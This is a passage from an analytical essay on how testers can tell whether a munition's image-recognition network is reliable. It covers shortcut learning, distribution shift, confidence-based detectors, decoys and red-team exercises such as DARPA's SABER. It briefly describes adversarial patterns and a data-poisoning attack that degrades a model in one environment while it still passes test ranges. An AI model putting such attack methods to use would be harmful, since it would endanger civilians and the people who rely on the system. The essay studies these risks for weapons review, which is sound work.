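Testers can tell the two networks apart by separating features that occurred together in training, for example by parking a howitzer on grass and a tractor on churned earth. If they photograph ten tractors on churned earth, the first network in the table has less than one chance in 1,000 of mistaking three or more for howitzers, while the second will mistake all ten. Exposing a strong shortcut this way takes only a few pictures, whereas ruling out a small failure probability takes hundreds of flights. Testers also don't need to know anything about the network's internal workings.

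Several of the cases above support the defender here. The COVID-19 networks' drop from above 0.99 to 0.76 or less was visible as soon as they were tested on X-rays from elsewhere, before anyone made a saliency map. Shaya summarises earlier work in which researchers replaced the ground in MSTAR test pictures with other ground, and accuracy fell to 50–60%. They didn't need to know whether brightness or texture was responsible to detect the problem. Shaya recommends reporting scores for the background alone and the vehicle alone beside every accuracy figure, which takes two extra training runs. A legal reviewer could reasonably insist on both scores.

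The critic answers that someone first has to suspect the right correlation. Nobody would have tested a horse classifier by pasting source tags onto cars before knowing about the tags. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* illustrates the difficulty with networks that each detect one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. It checks whether that shortcut alone can separate infected from uninfected patients. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one public COVID-19 collection and none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The second result is evidence against sharpness and contrast shortcuts in the curated collections, but those collections could still contain a shortcut that nobody had built a detector for.

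A test on new data can also miss a shortcut if the same correlation holds there. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks used the patient's position, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in both data sets. Part of the scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may therefore also have come from shortcuts. They conclude that explanation methods should be required before hospitals use such models.

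Defenders would do better to propose randomizing the test than to try to guess every correlation. If testers assign parking places and approaches by lot, as suggested earlier for unlisted conditions, and also choose by lot which vehicles crews drive beforehand, then mud, shade, slope and engine heat will have no systematic connection with vehicle type. A network that learned to use any of these in training will then make more errors on the range.

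Drawing lots can't separate a vehicle from features that are part of it. Suppose the army owns three captured howitzers, all with the same fresh green paint, and the network has learned to recognize the paint. It will pass every test with those three howitzers, wherever they stand and even if the background is removed. To expose this shortcut, testers would have to repaint the howitzers or borrow others, and they would do so only if they suspected the paint or wanted variety for its own sake. The critic's objection is strongest for shortcuts of this kind.

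### Searching for groups of failures

A computer can look for suspicious correlations without anyone naming them first. Searches for failing subgroups generally work as follows:

1. Run the network on labelled pictures that its engineers did not use for training.
2. Use a second program to group similar pictures together.
3. Calculate the error rate in each group.
4. Have people look at the worst groups and work out what the pictures in each have in common.

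In a test set of 1,000 pictures with the proportions in the table, the network that responds to churned earth makes 20 errors, or 2%. Ten of them are tractors on churned earth. If the program puts those ten in one group, the group's error rate is 100%, and anyone who looks at the pictures will see the churned earth. The search then meets the critic's objection in this case, because nobody had to suspect the ground beforehand.

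It will also produce false leads. Suppose a network is wrong about 5% of pictures, with no pattern to its errors, and the program forms 1,000 groups of ten. About 11 or 12 groups will contain at least three errors by chance. Testers should therefore collect new pictures that share whatever a high-error group seems to have in common, and check whether the network gets those wrong too.

The search also depends on pictures in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Without any tractors on churned earth or howitzers on grass, the second network in the table would make no errors to group. The first of the two COVID-19 data sets had this problem, because the X-rays of infected patients came from publications and websites, and those of uninfected patients came from a single hospital. A search on held-out pictures from the training source is therefore weakest when the correlation is perfect, which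 is also when a network is most likely to learn it.

Simulation can supply some of the missing pictures. If a simulator places vehicles on randomly chosen types of ground, a falsification search will come across tractors on churned earth even if nobody specified that combination. This works for anything the simulator's makers let vary independently of the vehicle, which probably includes the ground and the light but not the pattern of rust on captured howitzers.

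Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a program that makes a saliency map for every picture and groups the maps by similarity, so it can detect a shortcut even in pictures that the model gets right. It found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. One group centred on the horse and rider, two on source tags in pictures of different formats, and one on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding.

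The program also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The researchers' software added padding to make pictures square, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through saliency maps for all 20 categories by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

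That result partly supports both sides. Nobody had suspected the padding, and a search for errors might never have found it, so the critic is right that test scores alone can leave a shortcut hidden. But the researchers found it without working out what any unit in the network computed, and a simple test confirmed it. Saliency maps are a kind of explanation that takes much less work than a mechanistic one, and a manufacturer could use them to look for shortcuts in the munition's network before the first flight.

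It would still miss some shortcuts, because a saliency map marks only a location. If the network has learned the howitzers' fresh paint or hot engines, the maps will highlight the vehicle, and an engineer may conclude that nothing is wrong. To catch such a shortcut, testers would have to include old, cold and badly painted howitzers, along with tractors with hot engines.

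## Distribution shift between the test and the battlefield

A network that has learned to recognise churned earth can score 98% on the range where engineers photographed the vehicles, then fail over a ploughed field because the pictures are different. This kind of distribution shift can also lower accuracy in a network that has learned no shortcut. According to the first half of P4, armed forces can avoid the problem by using a weapon only in conditions that testers have tried. To do that, they have to know which differences from the test conditions matter and notice when a mission would involve one.

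### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a picture from the munition's camera and y the true type of vehicle in it. Let p_test stand for probabilities in the trials and p_field for probabilities in use.

The inputs can change while each picture keeps its meaning, which statisticians call covariate shift:

p_field(x) ≠ p_test(x), but p_field(y | x) = p_test(y | x)

If testers flew in summer, their pictures show green pasture, while pictures from a winter war will show snow. A howitzer should still be labeled a howitzer, but the camera now records scenes that were rare or missing in the trials.

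The mix of vehicles can change while each type keeps its appearance, which is called label shift:

p_field(y) ≠ p_test(y), but p_field(x | y) = p_test(x | y)

For example, the range may have as many howitzers as other vehicles, while the search area has 3 howitzers and 400 other vehicles. In the earlier example, this change alone cut the network's precision from above 99% to 57%.

Finally, the relation between picture and vehicle can change, even after allowing for a new mix of vehicles. This is concept shift:

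p_field(y | x) ≠ p_test(y | x)

In the trials, every warm tracked hull with a long tube on top was a howitzer. Suppose the fire service in the country at war uses old tank hulls fitted with water cannon. From 3 km, such a fire engine may look the same as a howitzer in infrared. An infrared image that always showed a howitzer in the trials would then sometimes show a fire engine, and no network could tell which from that image alone.

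A real war would probably involve all three kinds of distribution shift at once. An enemy can cause them deliberately, but they also happen unintentionally.

### What reweighting can repair

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, describe data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions, each with its own fixed distribution of examples. If only the proportions of the mixture change, testers can predict the new accuracy from results they already have. Suppose they have tested the munition's network over two kinds of ground:

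| Ground | Accuracy in tests | Share of test pictures | Share of field pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 98% | 90% | 20% |
| Towns | 70% | 10% | 80% |

test accuracy = 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%

field accuracy = 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 70% = 75.6%

The network makes five times as many errors in the field as in the tests, although it is no worse over either kind of ground. A legal reviewer who saw only the 95.2% would have had no warning of this, but one who had the accuracy over each kind of ground and a forecast of where the army would fight could have calculated the 75.6% in advance. This calculation is called reweighting because it keeps the measured accuracies and changes only the weight given to each.

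The forecast is less certain than the original score. If the test set had 1,000 pictures, only 100 came from towns, so the 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Towns make up 80% of the field pictures, which gives the forecast a margin of about 7 points. With 500 pictures from each kind of ground, the forecast's margin would fall to about 3 points. Testers who don't know where the army will fight should therefore collect many pictures in every condition, including those they expect to be rare.

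Reweighting cannot correct for conditions that are missing from the tests. Suppose the field mix is 20% open ground, 60% towns and 20% snow-covered fields, and nobody has tested the network over snow. The tested conditions contribute 61.6 percentage points to the overall accuracy. Snow could add between 0 and 20 points, so the testers can say only that overall accuracy will be between 61.6% and 81.6%.

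The forecast also fails if accuracy changes within a condition. The 70% accuracy was measured in intact towns, but shelling fills streets with rubble, burning cars and half-collapsed walls. If the network is right only 50% of the time in such streets, field accuracy is 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 50% = 59.6%. The forecast of 75.6% would be too high even though the planners correctly predicted how much of the fighting would take place in towns.

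### Measured drops in accuracy

These numbers are an invented illustration, but researchers have measured how distribution shift affects image classifiers, beginning with a case in which they tried hard to avoid any shift.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost ten years. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website as the originals, uploaded at around the same time, and gave workers the original labelling instructions. Chance alone would have changed accuracy by about one percentage point, but the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, which suggests that engineers had not simply tuned the later ones to the old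 test set.

Most of that drop later turned out to come from a bias in how the new photographs were chosen. Recht and colleagues had matched new photographs to old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a photograph showed the labelled object. They measured this with only about ten workers per photograph, so some confusing photographs got a high value by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured again with 40 workers per photograph and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

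The correction makes neural networks look less fragile than the first study did, but it should give weapon testers little reassurance. A careful team tried to reproduce a test and, without noticing, made it harder, which lowered most models' scores by about eight points. Two armies could likewise follow the same written test plan and get quite different scores because one parked its vehicles where they were easier to see.

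Koh and colleagues guarded against this problem where they could. For several of their ten data sets, they compared two models on the same new pictures, one trained only on old conditions and the other on a mixture of old and new. Any difference must then come from the training data, since both models face equally hard pictures. Three of the results involve tasks somewhat like the munition's:

| Task | What changed | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
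|---|---|---|---|
| Classify land use in satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | Training images from before 2013, test images from 2016 onwards | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Find heads of wheat in overhead images | New countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Find tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |

The comparison for tissue slides is weaker because the two scores come from different slides. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust, but on most of the data sets none of them helped.

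In the satellite images, the difference in accuracy between regions appeared only in the later years. A tester who had compared regions using images from the training period would have concluded that region didn't affect accuracy. Testing one shift at a time can therefore miss a loss of accuracy that appears when two shifts occur together, which is a reason to test combinations of conditions.

Koh and colleagues chose these data sets because the drops were large. They also looked at several real shifts that made little difference and left them out of the benchmark, including one in which driving systems recognised objects in new places. Their results show that natural shifts can be harmful, but not how often they are, so an army can't assume it knows whether a new country will greatly reduce its network's accuracy.

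### Accuracy that moves in a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence that test scores remain useful under shift, in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each shift, they trained many models on the old data, scored each on the old and new data, and plotted one score against the other on a rescaled graph. The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. R², which is 1 if every point lies on the line, was 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images. Models that scored better on the old data nearly always scored better on the new data too.

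This supports choosing between networks by their test scores. It doesn't tell an army how well the chosen network will do, because each shift has its own line. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, Recht and colleagues found:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

On a rebuilt test for CIFAR-10, another photograph collection, the line was:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

An old accuracy of 80% would correspond to 68.6% on the first line and 62.5% on the second. To find the line for a new battlefield, an army would need labelled pictures from that battlefield, and it could use those pictures to measure its network's accuracy directly.

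The pattern also has exceptions. On the tissue slides, models that scored 95% at the old hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows, on satellite images and coloured digits, that the pattern can also fail when some of the training labels are wrong. With the digits, it failed when models fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but held when training stopped earlier. People make mistakes when they label infrared pictures of distant vehicles, so an army would have to check whether the pattern holds for its own data.

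### Newer results from airborne radar

Most of those models are now more than five years old. Research on recognising vehicles by radar has had better data since Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) published, in *ATRNet-STAR*, the radar collection that Shaya later used to test background shortcuts. They spent nearly two years planning the collection, gathering and processing the data, and building a benchmark from it. They tried 15 recognition methods and found that those which had done well on earlier collections could not cope with changes of scene or viewing angle. Foundation models, which engineers first train on a large general collection, did better than the others.

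The drop is clearest in Shaya's 2026 experiments, where one network scored 96.8% on held-out pictures from its two training scenes, sandstone and bare soil, but 22.8% in new scenes. It did about equally badly in the new factory, city and woodland scenes. The foundation model SARATR-X scored only 16.8% on the new scenes, although it outscored the other network in Liu and colleagues' own tests.

Shaya also measured the effect of the radar's angle above the horizontal. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on held-out pictures from that angle. At other angles, accuracy depended mainly on the distance to the nearest training angle:

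| Gap to the nearest training angle | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Training on pictures from more angles didn't help if the total number of pictures stayed the same. For pictures taken at 45°, a network trained only at 30° scored 71.0%, and one trained at both 30° and 60° scored 71.3%. A manufacturer's statement that the training data "covers 15° to 60°" is therefore weak evidence of accuracy at the angles in between. More pictures at each angle might help, but Shaya's experiment was not designed to test that.

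The munition is unlikely to show the same percentages, because telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling howitzers from everything else. But armies can control and record the angle, and a gap of only 15° caused large drops in performance. Safdar and colleagues' infrared detector was similarly sensitive to distance. Keeping a weapon inside its tested conditions may therefore require much tighter limits than "daylight, clear weather, open country".

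### The Air Force's missile recogniser

The best-known military example is a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives a slightly different account from the common retelling, in which a system that was supposed to be 90% accurate turned out to be 25% accurate.

The experimental program first received data from a sensor searching for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor searching for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90% figure was the program's own confidence that it was right, not its score in an earlier test. Simpson blamed the training data and didn't think the Air Force should give up on such systems.

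Defense One doesn't name the program, give the number of pictures or explain what counted as a correct answer. It says the program performed well in perfect conditions but gives no accuracy figure for the original sensor. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so readers can't tell from the report how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test.

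The case is therefore poor evidence about how accurate military recognisers are in general, but better evidence that a change of viewpoint can badly reduce a military system's accuracy, which fits Shaya's measurements. It also gives some support to people who favour testing, because the Air Force found the problem by trying the program on different data, without having to explain its internal workings.

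The gap between 90% confidence and 25% accuracy also matters for keeping a weapon within its operating envelope. One way to do this is to have the weapon detect when it has left the envelope, and many methods for detecting this use the network's own confidence.

### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

Suppose the munition's software compares each picture with those its engineers used, and calls off an attack if the picture is too unfamiliar. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A simple version works as follows:

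1. Engineers choose a familiarity score, such as the highest confidence that the network gives to any vehicle type.
2. They run the network on held-out pictures from the tested conditions and set a threshold so that, say, 95% of those pictures score above it.
3. In flight, the munition attacks only if the picture of its target scores above the threshold.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) summarises several alternatives. Engineers can train several networks and treat uncertainty in their combined answer as a sign that a picture is unfamiliar. They can also train a separate model to estimate how probable a picture is, given the training pictures.

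Any such detector can wrongly call off an attack on an ordinary howitzer or wrongly let through an attack on something unfamiliar. Suppose that in 1,000 missions, the munition is about to attack a howitzer 900 times and an unfamiliar object 100 times. The detector stops 5% of the attacks on howitzers and 80% of the attacks on unfamiliar objects. That leaves 855 attacks on howitzers and 20 on unfamiliar objects, so the share of attacks that are mistaken falls from 10% to 2.3%. The detector also stops 45 attacks on howitzers, a loss that a commander might well accept.

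Engineers can measure the 5% fairly easily because it concerns pictures from the tested conditions. The 80% depends on which unfamiliar objects they use to test the detector. If they use ships and aeroplanes, it may score very well, but it is more likely to miss combine harvesters and fire engines. If the detector stops only 30% of attacks on the unfamiliar objects it meets in the field, 70 mistaken attacks remain and the share is 7.6%. This measurement therefore has the same difficulty as P3, because testers have to choose examples of things they didn't expect.

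A network's confidence is also an unreliable guide in new conditions. Garg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even when confidence matches accuracy on familiar data, it seldom does on new data. In the Air Force program, for example, a detector based on the program's confidence would have missed most of the program's mistakes unless engineers had set the threshold very high.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would catch only some kinds of shift. It could flag snow if the training pictures contained none. But if the area contains more tractors than the test range did, every picture of a tractor may still look familiar, in which case the detector won't stop an attack. It would also miss a fire engine whose infrared picture matches a howitzer's. A detector is worth fitting to the munition, but it can't show that the test results still apply.

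### Estimating accuracy without labels

Before launching any weapons, an army could try to check the network's accuracy by sending an unarmed aircraft with the same camera over the area and running the network on its pictures. The pictures would have no labels, because nobody on the ground could say what each vehicle was. Even a large number of them might not reveal whether the network was working.

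A simplified example shows why they may not. Suppose that the network reports a howitzer whenever it detects a long tube above a hull. In trials with equal numbers of howitzers and tractors, it detects a tube on 90% of the howitzers and on 30% of the tractors, whose raised loaders can look similar. It is right 80% of the time. In the new area, the aircraft photographs 1,000 vehicles and the network reports 360 howitzers. At least two explanations fit:

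| | Only the inputs changed | Only the mix of vehicles changed |
|---|---|---|
| Howitzers in the area | 350 | 100 |
| Correct reports among the 360 | 270 (75%) | 90 (25%) |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 72% |

If only the inputs changed, 75% of pictures with a tube still show howitzers, as in the trials. If only the mix changed, howitzers and tractors each look the same as they did in the trials, so 100 howitzers produce 90 reports and 900 tractors produce 270. Both cases give the same unlabelled results, 360 pictures with a tube and 640 without, but most attacks would hit howitzers in the first case and tractors in the second.

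Garg and colleagues prove that, even with complete knowledge of the test data and of the new unlabelled pictures, nobody can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier without assumptions that fix how pictures relate to labels in the new conditions. No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. An army will get the wrong answer if it reweights its results for changed inputs when the mix of vehicles has changed, or for a changed mix when the inputs have changed.

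They still think estimates can be useful, and they offer a method for making them. Suppose that the network gets 5% of its labelled test pictures wrong, and that its confidence is below 0.62 on 5% of all the test pictures. If its confidence is below 0.62 on 20% of the pictures from a new area, the method estimates an error rate of 20%. Across a range of image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it depends on confidence falling as errors increase, so if the network makes errors with high confidence, the estimated error rate will be far too low.

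Labels make the network's accuracy much easier to estimate. If analysts can identify 200 randomly chosen vehicles from sharper pictures taken by another aircraft, they can estimate the accuracy to within about 6 percentage points. This is probably the most useful check an army could make before using the munition somewhere new. It requires a second aircraft that can survive over enemy ground, and the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same.

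### Limits on area, time and target type

The defender's best answer to distribution shift is that the army chooses where the munition searches, for how long and for what, so it can exclude conditions in which tests were poor or missing. A commander doesn't need to know how the network performs in a town if the munition never flies over one. In the reweighting example, a commander who launches only over open ground can expect the 98% measured there, as long as the ground resembles the ground in the tests.

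A time limit on the search helps because the contents of an area change after someone has looked at it. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft has just identified every vehicle in the search area, and a road brings in four more a minute. During a 30-minute search, 120 unchecked vehicles arrive. If one in 200 of them causes a false alarm, the new arrivals cause 0.6 false alarms on average, compared with 0.1 in a five-minute search.

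Limiting the target type helps if the remaining targets don't look like anything civilian. An air defence radar with a large antenna may be easier to distinguish from farm machinery than a howitzer is. But a rule that the munition may attack only howitzers doesn't by itself protect tractors, because the munition attacks whatever its network classifies as a howitzer.

Limits can be useful even if commanders sometimes break them. Let f be the chance of a mistaken engagement inside the tested conditions and ε the share of missions that stray outside them. Even if every stray mission ends in a mistake:

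overall chance of a mistaken engagement ≤ (1 − ε) × f + ε

If f is 1% and 5% of missions stray, the overall chance is at most 5.95%. To keep it below 2%, the army can let no more than about one mission in 100 stray. Miller and colleagues describe a general bound of this kind, in which accuracy can't change by more than a measure of the distance between the old and new distributions. Such bounds are usually too loose to be useful for pictures. A commander's limits make the bound useful because they let people measure the distance by counting the missions that stray.

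An army could estimate the breach rate ε without firing anything. It could give officers maps, weather forecasts and intelligence reports from past operations, ask them where they would launch, and then check what was in those areas. If 299 independent decisions produced no breach, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, a breach rate of 1% or more in similar operations. Pressure in a real war might make officers less careful, so the exercises should include urgent requests for support and incomplete intelligence.

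The bound still depends on defining what "outside" means. Officers can obey an order to avoid towns, fog and snow, because those appear on a map or in a forecast, but not an order to avoid whatever confuses the network. If low sun on one side of a vehicle causes mistakes and nobody has discovered this, a mission in low sun will count as inside the limits, and f will be higher than the tests suggested.

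Tight limits also reduce the number of targets an army can attack. The munition is most valuable where the army can't send people to look, which is also where the army knows least about conditions. If testers have approved the munition only for summer farmland in one region, a commander fighting a winter war elsewhere has to leave it in storage or accept a risk that nobody has measured.

According to Military Times, every Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to it limits its weapons differently, by leaving the final decision to strike to a human operator. A representative of one company, Aero Center, said this was to protect civilians. An operator who can see the target may notice firefighters standing beside a tracked vehicle, even if no tester thought of fire engines. The munition in the example has no operator after launch, so the people who set its limits would have to think of fire engines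 beforehand.

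## An opponent who chooses what the sensor sees

An army at war faces an opponent that studies its weapons and tries to repeat whatever makes them fail. Trials that sampled every natural condition in the right proportions could therefore be a poor guide to how often a munition will fail. A driverless car doesn't usually face such an opponent. Rain can make its camera perform badly, but only by chance, and other drivers usually have little to gain by confusing it.

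### Average and worst-case failure

Randomly drawn trials estimate the average failure probability, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs when nobody arranges it. An opponent instead looks for the conditions it can create that make failure most likely.

Suppose the munition always misses a howitzer under netting hung in a particular way, and never fails otherwise. Crews hang it that way by accident on 0.1% of missions, so the average failure probability is 0.1%. If the enemy discovers this and has its crews do it deliberately on 90% of missions, the munition will fail on just over 90% of them. The test report would still be correct about the missions that testers sampled.

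Testers would need about 3,000 flights without a failure to rule out a failure probability of 0.1%. An opponent that captured an intact munition and tried conditions at random would have a 95% chance of finding the netting within the same number of tries. But it could use a simulator, and a directed search would probably need fewer tries. The army also has to find every weakness, because the opponent needs to find only one.

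Assuming the worst case can be too pessimistic. An enemy cannot change the angle of the sun at noon, and an enemy that has never examined the munition may have to learn about it by seeing which of its own vehicles get hit. Defenders of P3 can therefore propose testing against what a realistic opponent could do. Designing such tests requires evidence about what opponents have done.

### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

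In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, partly to stop its forces from attacking Kosovo's Albanian population. *Disjointed War*, a RAND history of the campaign, compares three counts of the equipment that air strikes hit in Kosovo.

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled artillery | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
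| NATO's military headquarters, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO's assessors counted a strike as successful if at least two sources, such as cockpit video and findings on the ground, confirmed that an aircraft had hit what appeared to be a valid target. They also found that some strikes had hit decoys. The *Los Angeles Times* (1999) reported that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were wooden decoys draped with plastic sheeting. *Newsweek* took its figures from data gathered by a team that visited the strike sites and found few wrecks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* defends the higher counts and objects that *Newsweek* had only a working draft of one part of the team's findings.

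*Disjointed War* concludes that the damage remains uncertain but was probably modest. It attributes this partly to cloud, wooded and mountainous ground, and rules that required pilots to identify targets positively while flying too high to see them well. Pilots did bomb decoys, but given these other causes, the evidence doesn't show how much the decoys contributed to the campaign's poor result. The pilots also had no neural network, so Kosovo provides no error rate for learned perception.

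A pilot's account shows how a target can mislead an observer without elaborate deception. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, describes returning to six of his strike sites eleven years after the war. Witnesses confirmed his reports where he had seen the target, including a 2S1 howitzer. They did not confirm the one strike in which he had inferred it. There he had seen mud tracks leading to a large barn from freshly dug earth banks that resembled Serbian tank positions. A network that responds to churned earth would make much the same inference.

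Haun also recalls that decoys multiplied as the war went on, and that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days. A similar opponent could make the munition's pre-war test results out of date within a week. The army might not notice, since in Kosovo even inspectors on the ground couldn't determine how many tanks the aircraft had hit.

Both sides in Ukraine have used wooden and inflatable copies of weapons as decoys since 2022. It is well established that some decoys drew fire. Totals of the missiles wasted on them are less reliable, because these figures often come from the army that placed the decoys or from a company that sells them. In many of these strikes, people chose the target from drone video, so even an accurate total would not separate how well decoys fool people from how well they fool neural networks.

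### Patterns that mislead a detector

A neural network can also make mistakes that no person would. Researchers have made detectors miss vehicles in aerial pictures by placing printed patterns on or near the vehicles, which people can still easily recognize. The effect depends on distance, viewing angle and light, and a pattern that works when tested on a computer often works less well outdoors.

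DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, points out that most such studies gave the attacker unusual advantages, often including the network's weights and full control over its input. DARPA describes the results as a large upper bound on the attacks' effectiveness and considers it an open question whether attacks would come close to that bound in practice.

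That is a fair reading of the known attacks, but an enemy might invent more effective ones. These studies are good reason to test the munition with deceptive patterns, but they are not enough to estimate how often such patterns would succeed in a war.

### Lost targets and endangered civilians

Many deceptions only protect the enemy's equipment. Suppose the search area holds 3 howitzers and 9 decoys, and the network detects 90% of the howitzers and reports 80% of the decoys as howitzers. On average, it will report 9.9 howitzers, of which only 2.7, or 27%, will be real. The attacker wastes munitions on decoys while the howitzers keep firing. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I expressly permits camouflage and decoys, and if the decoys stand in empty fields, the attacker may have no legal problem either.

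The harm from attacking a decoy can depend on where the enemy puts it. The network may make the same mistake with a decoy in a farmyard as with one in an empty field, but in the farmyard the mistake can kill a family. Testers should therefore record what stands near each decoy the munition attacks, as well as how often it attacks one.

Someone could also alter a protected object to resemble a target, perhaps to provoke an attack and blame the army for it. If a search area contains 20 civilian vehicles and the network raises a false alarm on one in 200 of them, the average is 0.1 false alarms. If one of the vehicles is a bus altered so that the network classifies it as a howitzer 60% of the time, the average rises to about 0.7. The army could not predict this increase from tests on ordinary buses.

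In other cases, fighters adopt a civilian appearance. Haun watched Serbian troops drive between villages in confiscated civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules did not allow him to attack. A munition that attacks only howitzers would ignore those vehicles. Civilians would be in danger if the army responded by retraining the network to attack cars that carry fighters, because families travel in the same kinds of cars.

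Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. But under Article 51, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties towards civilians, including precautions in attack. A reviewer therefore can't dismiss a foreseeable deception as the enemy's fault. If trials show that a cheap alteration makes the munition attack buses, planners have to include that risk in the civilian harm they expect.

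### Testing against an opposing team

A red team plays the enemy and tries to make a system fail. Armed forces already use such teams to test computer security. DARPA's *SABER* says that the ability to assess fielded military AI in this way is still limited, and that the security risks in operation "remain largely unknown".

The programme plans to build a team that combines physical deception, network attacks, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. The team will try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and then to make a drone fail on missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments.

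In slides that share the call's title, Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, gives a formula for the team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, put on a common scale, and the three θ weights add up to 1. The team aims to raise R by 40% over the nine months.

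That increase could have different causes. Suppose the weights are equal, the first attack leaves the vehicle at 90% of its normal speed, and T and C are both 0.6. Then R is 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. If a second attack cuts the speed to 30% of normal with T and C unchanged, R rises to 2.0, an increase of 40%. But R also rises to 2.0 if the speed stays at 90% while T and C fall to 0.3. A reviewer would therefore need to see P, T and C separately to know whether the team had found a worse failure or a faster and cheaper way to cause a mild one.

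The programme scores speed and mission success, so none of these quantities measures harm to civilians. To help with the legal review of the munition, a team would need another goal, such as making it strike an ambulance or a bus. An attack that did this on, say, one mission in 50 could leave the mission success rate almost unchanged.

The tests cover weaknesses that ordinary trials could miss. In one of DARPA's examples, an attacker tampers with stored training data so that a model does worse in a particular environment but still performs well on test ranges. Testers can't rule out such tampering just by flying the munition, so the army also has to control who can change the data.

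DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the team will work with several levels of access to the system, from full knowledge to almost none. Comparing results across these levels would show how much an enemy gains by capturing a weapon. For a munition that can land unexploded on enemy ground, the results with full access seem the safer basis for a decision. The programme assesses weaknesses and does not develop defences, though the team will share its findings with the people who build the systems.

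DARPA's public documents contain plans and a scoring method but no measured results. Companies joined the programme only recently. The research software company Kitware (2026) announced its two-year contract in May 2026. The exercises run at the Secret level, and participants need DARPA's approval to publish. Useful findings may therefore reach military reviewers without ever becoming public.

### What a successful defence would prove

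Suppose an opposing team has ten tactics, and the army requires that none of them cause a mistaken engagement on more than 5% of missions. Testers fly the munition against each tactic under randomly drawn conditions. The formula for failure-free trials gives 59 flights per tactic, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. If none of the 590 flights produces a mistaken engagement, testers can claim with 95% confidence that all ten tactics have a failure probability of at most 5%.

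This result is stronger than an average because it holds whichever of the ten tactics the enemy prefers. The overall failure probability is a weighted average of the failure probabilities for the ten tactics, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the army doesn't have to forecast how often the enemy will use each tactic. The army does have to test enough variations of each tactic, because "netting" covers many arrangements and the enemy will choose among those too. If testers try only their own arrangement, the 5% limit applies only to that one.

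The calculation does not cover an eleventh tactic, which could have a failure probability of 100%. Testers can estimate how likely their teams are to discover new kinds of deception. Suppose several teams work separately and produce 40 successful deceptions, 10 of which are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is 10 / 40 = 25%, which would be a strong reason to keep searching.

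If only one of the 40 successes were of a kind that occurred once, the estimate would be 2.5%. The army could then reasonably stop using those teams, since they would mostly be repeating themselves. But the estimate applies only to the next success by a similar team, not to an enemy with other equipment, more time and thousands of soldiers whose lives depend on finding something new.

### Proofs instead of trials

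Defenders of testing can reply that mechanistic explanation hasn't produced worst-case guarantees for such networks either. An engineer might learn that the munition's network responds to a long barrel and a hot engine deck, which would suggest tactics for the opposing team but wouldn't show that nothing else can change the output. Any explanation short enough to read omits some of the network's computation, and a deception may work through what it omits.

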